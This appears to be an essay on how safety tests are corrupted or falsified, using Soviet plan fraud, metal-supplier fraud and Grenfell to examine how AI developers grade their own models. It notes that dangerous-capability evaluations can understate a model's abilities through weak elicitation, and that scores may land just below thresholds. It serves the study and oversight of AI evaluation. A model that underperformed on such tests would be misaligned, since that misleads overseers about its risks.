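# Institutional corruption, falsified testing and the safety of deployed AI

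## What a safety test is for and how it gets corrupted

A safety test is a trial of a product, machine or computer system to judge whether people can use it without unacceptable harm. Car makers crash cars into barriers, drug companies run clinical trials, and AI developers give a model many questions and tasks before releasing it. These tests, along with inspections, records and outside checks, make up safety assurance, which should justify confidence that a system is safe enough to use.

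Most people who rely on a safety test did not run it and could not repeat it. The developer, who knows the system best, usually runs the test, but also wants to sell the system and loses money if the test finds a fault. This conflict of interest exists even when the developer is honest.

### The test as a message

People who know a system use a safety test to inform people who must rely on it. The result is short, often a single word ("passed"), and stands for a long series of decisions. In a hypothetical case, a company builds an AI assistant that answers nurses' questions about drug doses, and a hospital wants to know whether to buy it.

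Someone at the company first sets the pass mark, such as no dangerous answers to 500 questions. Someone then chooses which drugs and patients to test and how to word the questions. This choice limits every later step, since 500 questions about adults can't show whether the assistant's answers about children are safe. Staff run the test on a particular version of the assistant, with particular settings and a certain amount of help. They record each answer as safe or dangerous, which takes judgement when, for example, the dose is right but a warning is missing. Someone writes the report and leaves out most of the detail, because no hospital will read 500 transcripts. Executives decide whether to release the assistant with both the report and the launch date in mind. After release, someone may or may not monitor how it performs on the wards. The figure to monitor then is the field failure rate,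 which is the number of failures per unit of real use, such as dangerous answers per thousand questions from nurses.

The hospital sees the same result, "passed", whichever of these stages contains a mistake. Later stages mostly cannot repair earlier ones, since perfect record-keeping on the wrong questions still produces a wrong answer. Use on the wards is the only stage where the questions come from someone other than the company, and even there the company may hold the logs.

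A false pass is a report that an unsafe system passed a safety test. The cause may be fraud, a rigged test or honest error, so the term does not imply blame.

### Institutional corruption

Bribery is the familiar way to corrupt a test. An inspector signs the certificate because he has been given money, which is a private gain and has no place in his job. *Theories of Institutional Corruption* (Thompson, 2018) calls this individual corruption and contrasts it with institutional corruption, which doesn't require a bribe. Thompson's standard example is the Keating Five, American senators who intervened with a regulator on behalf of a savings-and-loan owner who had donated to their campaigns. Senators have to raise campaign money, and helping constituents is part of the job. At least some of the five seem to have lacked the usual motives of corrupt politicians. Thompson thinks conduct like theirs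 can do as much damage as bribery, or more.

He looks at what the official gains, what the official gives, and what connects the two. Corruption is more institutional when the gain is something the institution needs anyway, when the favour is access more than a particular decision, and when the connection comes from how the whole arrangement tends to work, whether or not anyone has an improper motive. These are matters of degree, and real cases are often mixtures. Auditing is one of his examples outside politics. An audit firm needs fees, but it should not depend exclusively on fees from a company whose books it checks.

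Lawrence Lessig's *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013) describes institutional corruption as a "systemic and strategic influence which is legal, or even currently ethical" and which makes an institution less effective by diverting it from its purpose or weakening its ability to achieve it. Loss of public trust also counts if the institution needs that trust to work. Lessig compares the influence to a magnet beside a compass, which makes a sound needle point the wrong way.

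Lessig measures the deviation against the institution's purpose, while Thompson measures it against the institution's legitimate procedures, because people dispute what an institution is for. Thompson's worry applies to AI companies. If a company exists to make money for its shareholders, a lenient safety test that gets a product out early is consistent with that purpose, but it still diverts the testing from its own purpose, which is to inform the people who must rely on the system. So in safety testing, institutional corruption means incentives or dependencies, often legal ones, that divert the testing from informing those people.

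*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Brittney Gallagher, 2026) quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original safety rules of the AI developer Anthropic, as saying that the rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under the rules, a model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced a very costly slowdown. Karnofsky added that he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. He may well be right, but an outsider who knows only that the pressure existed has little way of telling how much it affected the company's judgments.

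Individual fraud is distinct from institutional corruption. An engineer who invents results to hide her own mistake from her employer commits fraud, though the incentives around her may be sound. In practice the two often occur together, because the rewards that bias an honest person's judgement also give a dishonest person a reason to lie.

The distinction affects the remedy. An employer can sack a bribed inspector, and the law can forbid the bribe, but a developer cannot do without revenue. Thompson concludes that in such cases reformers must find a better way to supply the gain, such as funding drug research from sources other than drug companies. Some philosophers think this approach excuses individuals too easily. Seumas Miller, whose work Thompson reviews, holds that institutional corruption typically requires a person who knew or should have known what was going on, or could at least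 have avoided contributing to it. Thompson holds that people can have a duty to fix a bad arrangement even if they never had a corrupt motive within it, and for a regulator or a board member that is probably enough. Lessig warns that calling an influence corrupting does not settle whether anyone should stop it, because the reform might do more harm than good.

### From honest error to invented data

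The ways a test can mislead form a scale, and the dose assistant can illustrate each step. Suppose it actually gives a dangerous answer to one in every 250 questions, which the hospital would consider far too often.

Honest error is the least culpable way for a safety test to go wrong. The team draws 500 questions fairly, sees no dangerous answer, and reports a pass, but it may only have been lucky. A system that answers 0.4% of questions dangerously has about a 13% chance (0.996^500) of getting through 500 questions without a slip. Honest error also arises when test questions differ from real ones. The second International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, cautions that evaluations before release do not always predict behaviour in the real world, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

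The next step is choosing a test because it is convenient. The company already owns a set of exam questions about common adult medicines, the assistant does well on them, and writing a new set would take two months, so the team uses the exam. Nobody hides anything, but the exam has no questions about premature babies or kidney patients, and none with the misspelt drug names that people type at four in the morning.

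The company can also report selectively. Suppose it tests five slightly different builds of the assistant, each on 500 fresh questions, and reports only the one with no failures. Every number in the report is true. But if all five builds are equally dangerous, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 52%, compared with 13% if the company tests only one.

When a team rigs the conditions, it interferes with the test itself. It might test the assistant at an expensive setting that rechecks every answer, when the company will sell a cheap setting that rechecks none. Or engineers might train the assistant on the test questions beforehand.

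At the top is invented data. The team gets through 320 questions before the deadline, and a manager marks the other 180 as safe.

A test is falsified when somebody knowingly makes its reported result different from what an honest test would have shown. Inventing data qualifies, and so does rigging the conditions if the people responsible know what they are doing. Selective reporting is harder to classify. A team that reports only its fifth build may be honest if it sincerely believes that build is better, but not if it knows all five are practically identical. Even choosing the convenient exam is falsification if someone chooses it *because* she knows the assistant makes mistakes about babies. Whether a test was falsified therefore depends on what people knew, which is usually the hardest thing for outsiders to prove. A falsified test also doesn't always mean the system is unsafe, since the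 manager with the 180 missing answers might have been covering for a safe assistant.

The lower steps are usually legal, but it seems like a mistake to treat them as minor next to fraud, as many people would, because the nurse gets the same wrong dose either way. They are probably also much more common, since a person has to be willing to risk a career to invent data, but may use the convenient exam just because the month is busy.

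Rewards also bias honest errors. Suppose the assistant fails its test with a launch waiting. The team reviews the failures, reasonably removes two ambiguous questions and tests again. But when the assistant passes, nobody looks for ambiguous questions. Errors that would otherwise have gone in both directions now mostly favor passing, even though each decision is defensible and an investigator would find no lie.

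### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives this as the original wording.

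*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions that were in place when people collected the data. The popular version of the law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase that leaves this out. For example, scores on the drug exam might track safe answers very well among assistants whose makers had never seen the exam, and stop doing so once makers begin to train for it.

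Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. One good example is a school programme in Texarkana that paid teaching contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught pupils the answers to specific questions on the final test.

Either law would have led one to expect trouble in Texarkana, but neither could have predicted that the contractors would cheat, that they would leak answers rather than alter scores, or that an outsider would catch them. In a later scheme of the same kind in Seattle, the teachers' union kept watch. Some numbers also stay fairly reliable in use. Campbell thought the American census and cost-of-living index were relatively immune to corruption, and he wanted researchers to study why. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart's law covers several distinct kinds of failure. The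 two laws therefore give a buyer grounds to suspect safety tests in general, but the buyer still has to find out who could have tampered with a particular test, how they could have done it, and who would have noticed.

### How developers test AI in late 2026

The company that builds an AI system is usually also the one that tests it and reports the results. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) complain in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that developers also decide what counts as passing and what the public gets to hear. Freedman and Hadfield are arguing for a bill that would license outside verifiers, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but their description is hard to dispute.

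When developers release a model, they report its test results and safeguards in a document called a system card. *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), an anonymous blog post from The AI Downside, says that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reported more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside experts. The post still describes such cards as closer to "a brochure the manufacturer chose to print" than to a safety certificate. That is a bit harsh, since an informed reader can check much of what a card contains, but the developer does choose what to include.

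A company's safety framework is its own published set of rules on which test results require which safeguards. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, and lists the precautions the company will take once a model reaches the threshold. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits to putting strong safeguards on such a model before releasing it.

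*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, identifies twelve companies with published safety frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine gave conditions for halting a release. Only seven committed to testing in a way that draws out a model's full abilities. This commitment matters because a company testing for dangerous abilities hopes for a low score, and low scores are easy to get. A model with too little time, poor tools or clumsy instructions will fail at things it could otherwise do.

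A company can also rewrite its framework. Gallagher recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. Gallagher, who writes from a campaign group's standpoint, objects that such laws still let companies decide what their frameworks say and check their own compliance. The case for leaving this to developers is that they understand their systems best, and Dean Ball, whom she cites, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. This is a decent reason to let engineers write the technical rules, but a much weaker one for letting a company judge whether it followed them.

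Developers decide what outsiders can see. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), some outside testers said they now sometimes had days with a model where they used to have weeks, and researchers often shared a single connection with a cap on use. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said companies grant this access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". This is close to Thompson's pattern, because testers need access to do their job, and that need can lead them to soften a report even if nobody asks them to.

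Outside evaluators gained more access in the autumn. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of what its chief executive had promised. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they worry that the findings could reveal trade secrets.

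## Finding out who gains from a pass: Soviet plan reporting and AI releases

Before looking at a test, a buyer or regulator with little technical knowledge can ask who gains if the system passes, how much they gain, and which of them would have to keep quiet about a false result. The Soviet economy is a good first case because the state set the rewards for success in advance, managers worked under those rewards for decades, and historians have since read the secret files on some managers who lied.

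### Plan targets and bonuses

The Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee, set priorities for the Soviet economy. Planners turned these into production quotas, which ministries and local authorities divided among factories and farms. A factory's quota, known as its plan, was usually set in rubles at fixed prices, while a farm had to deliver a certain weight of food. Plans had legal force, so falsely reporting that a plan had been met was a crime.

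The economist Joseph Berliner, who interviewed Soviet émigrés in the 1950s, found that a director who missed the monthly output target by one percentage point lost a bonus of 20 to 50 percent of his basic salary, and sometimes as much as 200 percent. The rest of the management team lost money too. A director who kept missing the target could expect reprimands, a transfer and lasting damage to his career. Going from 99 to 100 percent of the target was therefore worth far more to him than going from 90 to 99, though it added few tractors to the country's supply.

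Russians used the word *pripiski*, or "add-ons", for fictitious output that managers added to a report so that the plan appeared fulfilled. The economic historian Mark Harrison explains the main difficulty with this fraud in *pripiski (plan fraud)* (2016). If a steelworks reports its planned 100 tons but delivers 70, the customer soon notices that it is 30 tons short. The customer also has a plan to meet, and can report the steelworks. So a manager who wanted to lie had to win over the people the lie would hurt.

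### What the archives contain

Harrison's main study, *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), uses two sets of records. The first contains short summaries of 59 plan fraud trials, with 163 defendants, which justice ministries sent to Moscow. Courts held 160 of these trials by June 1947, after the government secretly ordered a crackdown in July 1946. The second set comes from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members, including most managers. Harrison found 101 of its investigations of plan fraud between 1943 and 1962. The investigators considered 88 of these cases proven and accused 454 people.

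In the files that give a figure, managers hid a large shortfall, averaging 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party cases. The state lost an average of about 124,000 rubles per trial and nearly 1.7 million per party case, when an ordinary monthly wage was between 570 and 1,000 rubles. The people involved gained less than the state lost, averaging about 80,000 rubles per trial and 170,000 per party case, mostly in bonuses they had not earned. Harrison could find the private gains for only 11 of the party cases.

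He classifies the frauds by the risks the manager took and the people he had to rely on. The safest method was to meet the plan from hidden stocks, workers or land. One cotton farm in Uzbekistan used undeclared fields to make its yields look higher. Only five of the party cases were of this kind. They came to light because the managers were also doing other things wrong, such as favouring relatives, and an insider complained.

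In 21 cases the manager reported unfinished work as finished, and the buyer agreed to wait. A tank factory in Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, reported that it had met its plan for August 1943, but it did not finish the work until 15 September. On the last day of September it still had 44 percent of that month's plan to do. The provincial party secretary knew this and told the director to catch up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had completed 100.3 percent of the plan, but it did not reach the target until 15 October. The scheme probably failed because the factory won third prize in a national competition, and its workers, who knew the truth, started grumbling.

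Another 15 cases were simple frauds, in which the manager had no hope of catching up and no partner to cover for him. Many of these involved quality. At the end of 1960, city leaders in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating. Some had no roof. The year before, the city executive had shared out a million-ruble bonus for a building plan that it had quietly reduced and still not completed properly.

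In the most elaborate frauds, which Harrison calls joint ventures, the buyer was a full partner. In November 1960 the state purchasing office in Ovruch, a Ukrainian farming district, paid local farms 680,000 rubles for 2,000 tons of potatoes, which the farms promised to deliver in spring. When spring came, the farms paid the office 1.4 million rubles to "buy back" potatoes they had never delivered. The farms could show that they had met their plan, and the office could show that it had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the planned profit. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, and the workers in eastern Ukraine who should have eaten the potatoes went hungry. The 23 joint ventures involved more than 12 people on average, compared with at most five for the other methods. The largest of all the party cases involved 76 people.

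Buyers joined in partly because they depended on their suppliers. A factory that reported a late delivery might get worse deliveries afterwards, and it usually had no other supplier. The armed forces had their own inspectors and could be stricter. Sometimes, as in Ovruch, the buyer also had a plan to meet. Superiors joined in because they took credit for the factories and farms below them. On paper, the buyer and the provincial secretary were checks on the director, but anyone who relied on them without asking what they stood to gain would have been misled.

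### The Riazan meat affair

In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted his country to catch up with the United States in meat production. Riazan, a farming province south-east of Moscow, had just tripled its milk yields, and its party first secretary, Aleksei Larionov, enthusiastically supported Khrushchev's farm policies. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) reconstructs what happened next from party archives.

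On 30 December 1958 the province's party conference pledged 75,000 tons of meat for the coming year, about one and a half times the official plan of 51,000. A few days later an official arrived from Moscow and asked, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf, for "three plans", or 150,000 tons. Larionov agreed, and within a week *Pravda*, the party newspaper, printed the pledge on its front page.

By 1 October 1959 Riazan province was still 25,000 tons of meat short of its second plan, but 26,300 tons then appeared in ten days. There weren't enough cattle for the third plan, so Larionov set up a "meat commission". Its members telephoned district officials at night to demand hundreds of tons by morning, and took animals straight from farms and households. On 16 December the province announced that it had delivered 150,000 tons.

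It had really produced about 60,000 tons. Officials had bought another 39,500 tons in markets and shops, often outside the province, which was expensive but legal. About 31,200 tons were cattle that farms had supposedly weighed for the state and kept for fattening, but the farms had counted some of these animals twice and invented others. At least 16,800 tons depended on fake receipts. Cooperative shops sold meat back to the farms, which then submitted it to the state as new.

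Inspectors came close to the truth twice in 1959. In the spring, Ministry of Agriculture officials found deception on 11 state farms, and in October two statisticians arrived to investigate the sudden 26,300 tons. Larionov appealed to Moscow each time, and his superiors halted the first inquiry and recalled the statisticians. He then pledged 200,000 tons for 1960. By summer he could no longer hide the shortage, and on 22 September, just before his dismissal, he killed himself. The campaign left the province's collective farms almost 350 million rubles in debt. Khrushchev's colleagues held Riazan against him when they removed him in 1964.

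The Riazan milk figures that had impressed Khrushchev were false too. District officials had been padding them since about 1954. The padding went undetected and helped to produce a target that the officials could meet only by falsifying figures on a larger scale.

Rewards only partly explain what happened in Riazan. Gorlizki compares it with Kirov, a similar province whose first secretary, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was obsessed with beating Riazan and bullied his subordinates even harder. Yet in 1959 Kirov submitted under 1,000 tons of meat on fake receipts and 3,100 tons of cattle kept for fattening. Gorlizki argues that forging receipts required many officials who trusted one another. In Riazan, Larionov promoted and protected his district secretaries, and of the 18 he relied on most, 15 kept their posts from 1956 to 1960. Pcheliakov replaced 40 of his 42 in two years, so few people in Kirov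 would take such a risk for him or for each other. Two provinces are not much evidence, but the comparison is a reason not to treat a loyal, stable team as a sign of honest reporting.

### How much managers cheated

Riazan was an extreme case, and scholars have long disagreed about what ordinary managers did. Before the archives opened, much of the evidence came from émigrés. Berliner's informants said that managers frequently "borrowed" output from the next month but rarely dared to make up a figure entirely. Stephen Shenfield and Philip Hanson, who interviewed former Soviet statisticians, concluded that pripiski were widespread but not usually large. However, the Soviet authorities let only low-level staff emigrate, who often knew about a fraud only at second hand.

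In 1956 the economist Alec Nove proposed a "law of equal cheating". He accepted that Soviet output figures were too high but saw no reason for managers to exaggerate more in one year than in another. If they didn't, the growth rates would still be about right. For example, if every factory always reports 5 percent too much, a real rise from 100 to 110 appears as a rise from 105 to 115.5, which is still 10 percent. Nobody had tested Nove's assumption, and Gregory Grossman and Shenfield objected that managers might well cheat more when targets were harder to meet. If overreporting rises from 5 to 10 percent from one year to the next, real growth of 10 percent appears as about 15 percent.

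The party files are evidence that the amount of cheating varied over time. Cases peaked during the war, in 1952 and in 1960, and fell to almost nothing after each peak. Harrison found that each extra case in a year went with an average loss more than 10 percent larger. If the peaks had appeared only because the party looked harder, it should have caught more petty offences and the average loss should have fallen. The control commission also admitted in 1961 that it had neglected warnings about fraud in agriculture, so the last wave rose while few people were looking.

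It is less clear that tighter targets caused the waves. The 1960 peak fits that explanation, given Khrushchev's demands for meat, and in his later article Harrison judges that Shenfield was "on the right track". But in the original study he could not match the waves to changes in economic conditions, and suspected that managers were copying one another. He also thinks fraud probably did not distort long-run growth figures much, so Nove may have been roughly right about growth over decades, though wrong about particular years.

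The archives don't show how many managers cheated, because they contain only detected cases, mostly ones that somebody thought worth reporting to Moscow. A shortfall of 25 percent may be normal in the files but very unusual among factories as a whole. Harrison tries to estimate what is missing. In surveys of scientists, 2 percent admitted to inventing data and 34 percent to lesser faults such as dropping awkward data points. If managers were similar, he reasons, there must have been at least a hundred petty frauds for each one in the files. He also finds fewer conspiracies of three to five people in the files than a smooth distribution would predict, and infers that groups of this size were best at escaping detection. Both arguments are ingenious, but the first assumes that factory directors cheated as scientists do, and the second assumes the smooth distribution. The files therefore don't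 show how likely a manager was to be caught.

### When lying pays

In the economics of crime, which Gary Becker founded in 1968, people break a rule when they gain more from it than they expect to lose. If *G* is the gain from a false report, *p* the chance of detection and *L* the penalty, a manager who cares only about money falsifies when *G* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose a director has missed his target, and an honest report will cost him a bonus of 0.3 of a year's salary. He thinks that if he lies, he has a 5 percent chance of getting caught and losing three years' salary. His expected penalty is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 of a year's salary, which is half the bonus, so he lies. Lying would stop paying if the chance of detection rose above 10 percent or the penalty rose above six years' salary.

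A director who can meet the target honestly gains nothing by lying, so a harder target tempts more directors, as Grossman and Shenfield expected. The chance of detection in the formula is the director's own guess, which he may base on what he has seen colleagues get away with. Many people also dislike lying enough to give up some money to avoid it, at least when the lie is big. A director who needs help from the buyer, the accountant or the party secretary also has to consider what each of them could gain or lose, because any of them who expects to lose by the fraud may report it.

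The formula leaves out the damage to everyone else. In the party cases, the state lost roughly ten rubles for every ruble the participants gained, so a fraud could be worth it to them and still be disastrous for the public.

Market economies have the same problem in a milder form. Harrison cites a 2009 survey of some 2,600 companies by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Among companies that didn't tie senior executives' pay to performance, 6.6 percent had experienced accounting fraud. The share rose to 10.5 percent where performance determined up to half of executives' pay, and to 15.5 percent where it determined more than half. Companies that pay large bonuses may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the bonuses caused the fraud, but a buyer should still ask how a developer pays the people who approve its tests.

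### The same map for an AI developer

An AI company has release dates to meet instead of a state plan. If a model fails a safety test shortly before release, the company has to fix it, add safeguards or wait, while competitors sell theirs. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year by August 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). That is over $3 billion a month, although delaying one model would put only part of that at risk. The company was also preparing to list its shares on the stock market, which makes bad news especially expensive.

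AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so the engineer who builds a model, the evaluator who tests it and the executive who approves it may all gain from its release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator owns shares worth four years' salary, and that failing the model would cut their value by 5 percent. A pass then saves her 0.2 of a year's salary, not far below the Soviet director's bonus. If the truth came out later and halved the share price, she would lose two years' salary. Leaving aside her job and her conscience, she can expect to gain money from a false pass if she thinks the chance of exposure is below 10 percent. If she can sell her shares before anything goes wrong, she avoids that loss, so an outsider should find out when staff can sell their shares as well as how many they own.

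The thresholds in safety frameworks are a bit like the 100 percent mark in a Soviet plan, because a small change in the result can have large consequences, except that the developer wants to stay below the mark. People who falsified Soviet plan reports rarely claimed much more than they needed. In 16 party cases where Harrison could find the false figure, the lowest was 100 percent of the plan and the median was 100.9. An auditor could likewise look for scores on tests of dangerous abilities that fall just below a threshold. This won't always be possible, since a developer releases few major models and words some thresholds too loosely for any score to show whether a model has crossed them.

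The map should also include outsiders who might keep quiet. Evaluators who need the developer's permission to test its next model are in a similar position to a Soviet factory that needed next month's steel from its supplier. A business customer that has already built a product on the model may also not want to hear that the model is unsafe.

It also matters who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had merged safety and research under a new vice-president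 earlier in July. The company told TNW that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. It did not dispute that it had divided the work by subject.

OpenAI called the change streamlining. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business. TNW also gives a reasonable safety argument for the change: warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with the engineers are closer to the models. In early August, after the reorganisation, someone at OpenAI was still willing to make the expensive decision to slow its next model, because the model's cyber abilities had reached a threshold that the company calls critical. OpenAI has not said who made that decision.

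Even so, the new arrangement's incentives seem worse. Members of a separate risk team may own the same shares as everyone else, but their manager need not judge them by whether the product ships on time. A specialist inside a product team has colleagues, and perhaps a boss, who are waiting for her approval. If Jain really decides these specialists' pay and promotion, and can back them against the product teams, much of the separation remains. A board member could quickly check this by asking who sets each assessor's bonus and who can overrule her. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards at each stage from training to release, and the board member could ask the same questions about each one.

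Employees do not always follow their financial interests. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, though many of them presumably owned shares that could lose value if the company slowed down. So knowing who gains from a pass can help a buyer decide what to check more closely, but it is not evidence that anyone has lied.

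The Soviet comparison is weakest on who can punish the developer. A Soviet factory that received bad steel usually could not switch suppliers, and no rival steelworks stood to profit by exposing the one it had. An AI company that sells an unsafe model can lose customers, competitors can test the model and publish its failures, and courts can award damages. These threats raise the chance of detection and the penalty, and they probably keep many companies more honest than a Soviet director would have been. But the penalties fall mainly on the company, and the executive who approved the test may have left before they are imposed. Competition also makes a late release more expensive, which increases the gain from a false pass.

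The Soviet customer was better off in one way, because he could weigh the steel and see that 30 tons were missing. A hospital that buys the dose assistant can't tell on delivery that it is unsafe, and might have to check its answers for months to find out. With rarer dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, customers may never notice anything wrong, and most of the victims would be people who had never bought the product.

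## Checking whether results were invented: fraud by suppliers

Nobody can tell how strong steel is by looking at it, so buyers of critical parts ask the supplier to test a sample from each batch and send a certificate with the results. Some suppliers have lied on the certificate. Takata's airbags and Volkswagen's diesel cars are famous cases of deceptive testing, but official records also give detailed accounts of cases involving two American metal suppliers and the companies whose panels and insulation burned at Grenfell Tower in London.

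### Sapa's rocket parts

Sapa Profiles, which later became Hydro Extrusion Portland, made aluminium extrusions in Oregon by pushing hot metal through a shaped hole. It checked them by tensile testing, in which a machine stretches a small sample until it breaks. The test measures the stress at which the metal starts to stretch permanently, the most stress it can take, and how far it stretches before breaking. Industry standards set a minimum for each. When a sample failed, Sapa had to test again or scrap the metal, which delayed orders and cost money.

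In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019), its parent company admitted to two schemes, and prosecutors agreed to drop a fraud charge if the company kept to certain terms for three years. In one, from at least 1996 to about 2006, the manager of a small Sapa plant altered failing results by hand, for example by turning a 1 into a 7 or whiting out a number and writing in a better one. His ink sometimes didn't match the laboratory's, but an assistant then typed the new figures onto a certificate. He and his staff falsified about 2,019 results, which went to more than 200 customers.

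The plant's manager did not cheat every time metal failed a test. In spring 2002, two batches that Sapa made for a government contractor failed their tests. The manager ordered a retest both times, and Sapa told the contractor about the second failure. The plant then made a third batch and sent four samples to an outside laboratory, and all four failed. Someone at the plant changed a 5 to an 8 and whited out another failing result. Sapa certified the metal, and some of it ended up in missiles. The laboratory had reported the failures, but it sent its report to the plant instead of the customer.

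Dennis Balius, who ran the laboratory at Sapa's main plant, led the other scheme from about 2002 to 2015. He altered results in the company's computers and emailed technicians to "bump" failing numbers. He also had them run the testing machines too fast, then slow them down before customer visits and audits. He and his technicians altered at least 4,126 results for about 251 customers. Sapa made roughly $1.8 million in profit on the orders in both schemes. Over the same years, the plant manager received about $170,000 in bonuses and Balius about $51,000, partly for keeping production up.

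Employees reported both schemes internally, but nobody stopped either one. Near the end of the handwritten scheme, the plant manager told an employee not to let Balius, who was auditing the plant, look in a certain filing cabinet. The employee looked inside, found years of altered forms and told Balius, who by then was altering results himself. The employee later told a quality manager, who answered that new software would soon make handwritten changes impossible. In July 2014 a technician wrote to the manager of the main plant that faking tests was "a daily practice". The plant manager asked the same quality manager to speak to the technician, and the alterations continued.

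The loss of two satellites eventually exposed the fraud. NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and its Glory satellite in 2011 failed to reach orbit because the protective shell at the top of the rocket did not open. Investigators could not at first find the root cause. NASA's *T9 MIB Public Release Summary*, on the loss of Glory, notes that they had no physical evidence to examine. NASA kept looking, and in April 2013 its inspector general demanded records from Sapa. The company first supplied black-and-white scans, which hid the different ink colours. In 2014 investigators asked for the original forms, and Sapa's lawyers noticed the colours while preparing them. Balius did not tell the lawyers about his scheme, which continued until the company discovered it in summer 2015.

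NASA blames both launch failures on Sapa's aluminium, which was used in a joint that had to break for the shell to open, and puts the loss at more than $700 million. Sapa has admitted the fraud but disputes that its aluminium caused the failures, and no court has decided the question. When NASA tested metal from a 2007 order that Sapa had certified as passing, the metal failed, but nobody could recover the original computer data to check whether Balius had altered it. NASA's explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. Sapa's $46 million penalty went to NASA, the Department of Defense and others, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*. Balius received three years in prison, and the company was barred from government contracts.

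### Bradken's submarine steel

Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, was the US Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarine hulls. The Navy requires steel that is strong and tough enough to survive events such as a collision. Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, falsified test results for 32 years to hide failures. She did this for over 240 batches, about half of what the foundry produced for the Navy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022).

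In May 2017 a laboratory employee discovered that someone had altered the test cards. Prosecutors found no evidence that Bradken's management had known before then. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), the company reported the discrepancies to the Navy but then misleadingly suggested that they were not fraud. This delayed the Navy in finding out how much danger its crews were in.

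The judge called Thomas's offence "a crime of pride and ego", because Thomas thought she knew better than the people who set the standards. A buyer who looked only for people with a financial stake in passing results might well have missed her. She received 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine. Bradken paid $10.9 million and, like Sapa's parent, accepted a deferred prosecution.

South China Morning Post's *Metallurgist admits faking steel test results* reports that nobody alleged that any hull had failed. This is only mildly reassuring, since a hull casting may never face the loads that the tests were for unless the submarine is in a collision or combat. The Navy has spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 hours of engineering work on assessing the 30 affected submarines, and it will have to keep monitoring some of the parts. It says the submarines are safe but would not explain how it made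 sure, according to Defense News' *Navy says it ensured sub safety after faked strength tests surfaced* (2022).

### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) examines the companies that made the wall materials. The main fuel was Arconic's cladding panels, which had a plastic core between two thin sheets of aluminium. Insulation behind the panels, mostly a Celotex product, added to the fire.

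Builders can rivet Arconic's panels flat to a frame, or fold them into shallow trays, called cassettes, and hang them on rails. A French laboratory tested both forms in December 2004. The riveted panels were rated class B, a fairly good European fire rating. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panels were giving off too much heat. Arconic's staff treated this as a freak result without repeating the test, and told customers that the product was class B in either form. Later tests also went badly, and the inquiry concluded that the company knew by 2011 at the latest that the 2004 cassette result was not a freak.

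Arconic then applied for a certificate from the British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products. Its contract required it to hand over all its test data, but it sent only the riveted result. The board could have caught this, since the French report stated that the B rating covered only riveted panels, but it never asked for a test of the cassettes. It issued the certificate in January 2008, and in 2014 Arconic used it to help sell panels for Grenfell Tower, where builders hung them as cassettes. Even the riveted result may have been dishonest, since Claude Wehrle, who handled Arconic's applications, wrote in 2016 that the company had got its B by "arranging" the test.

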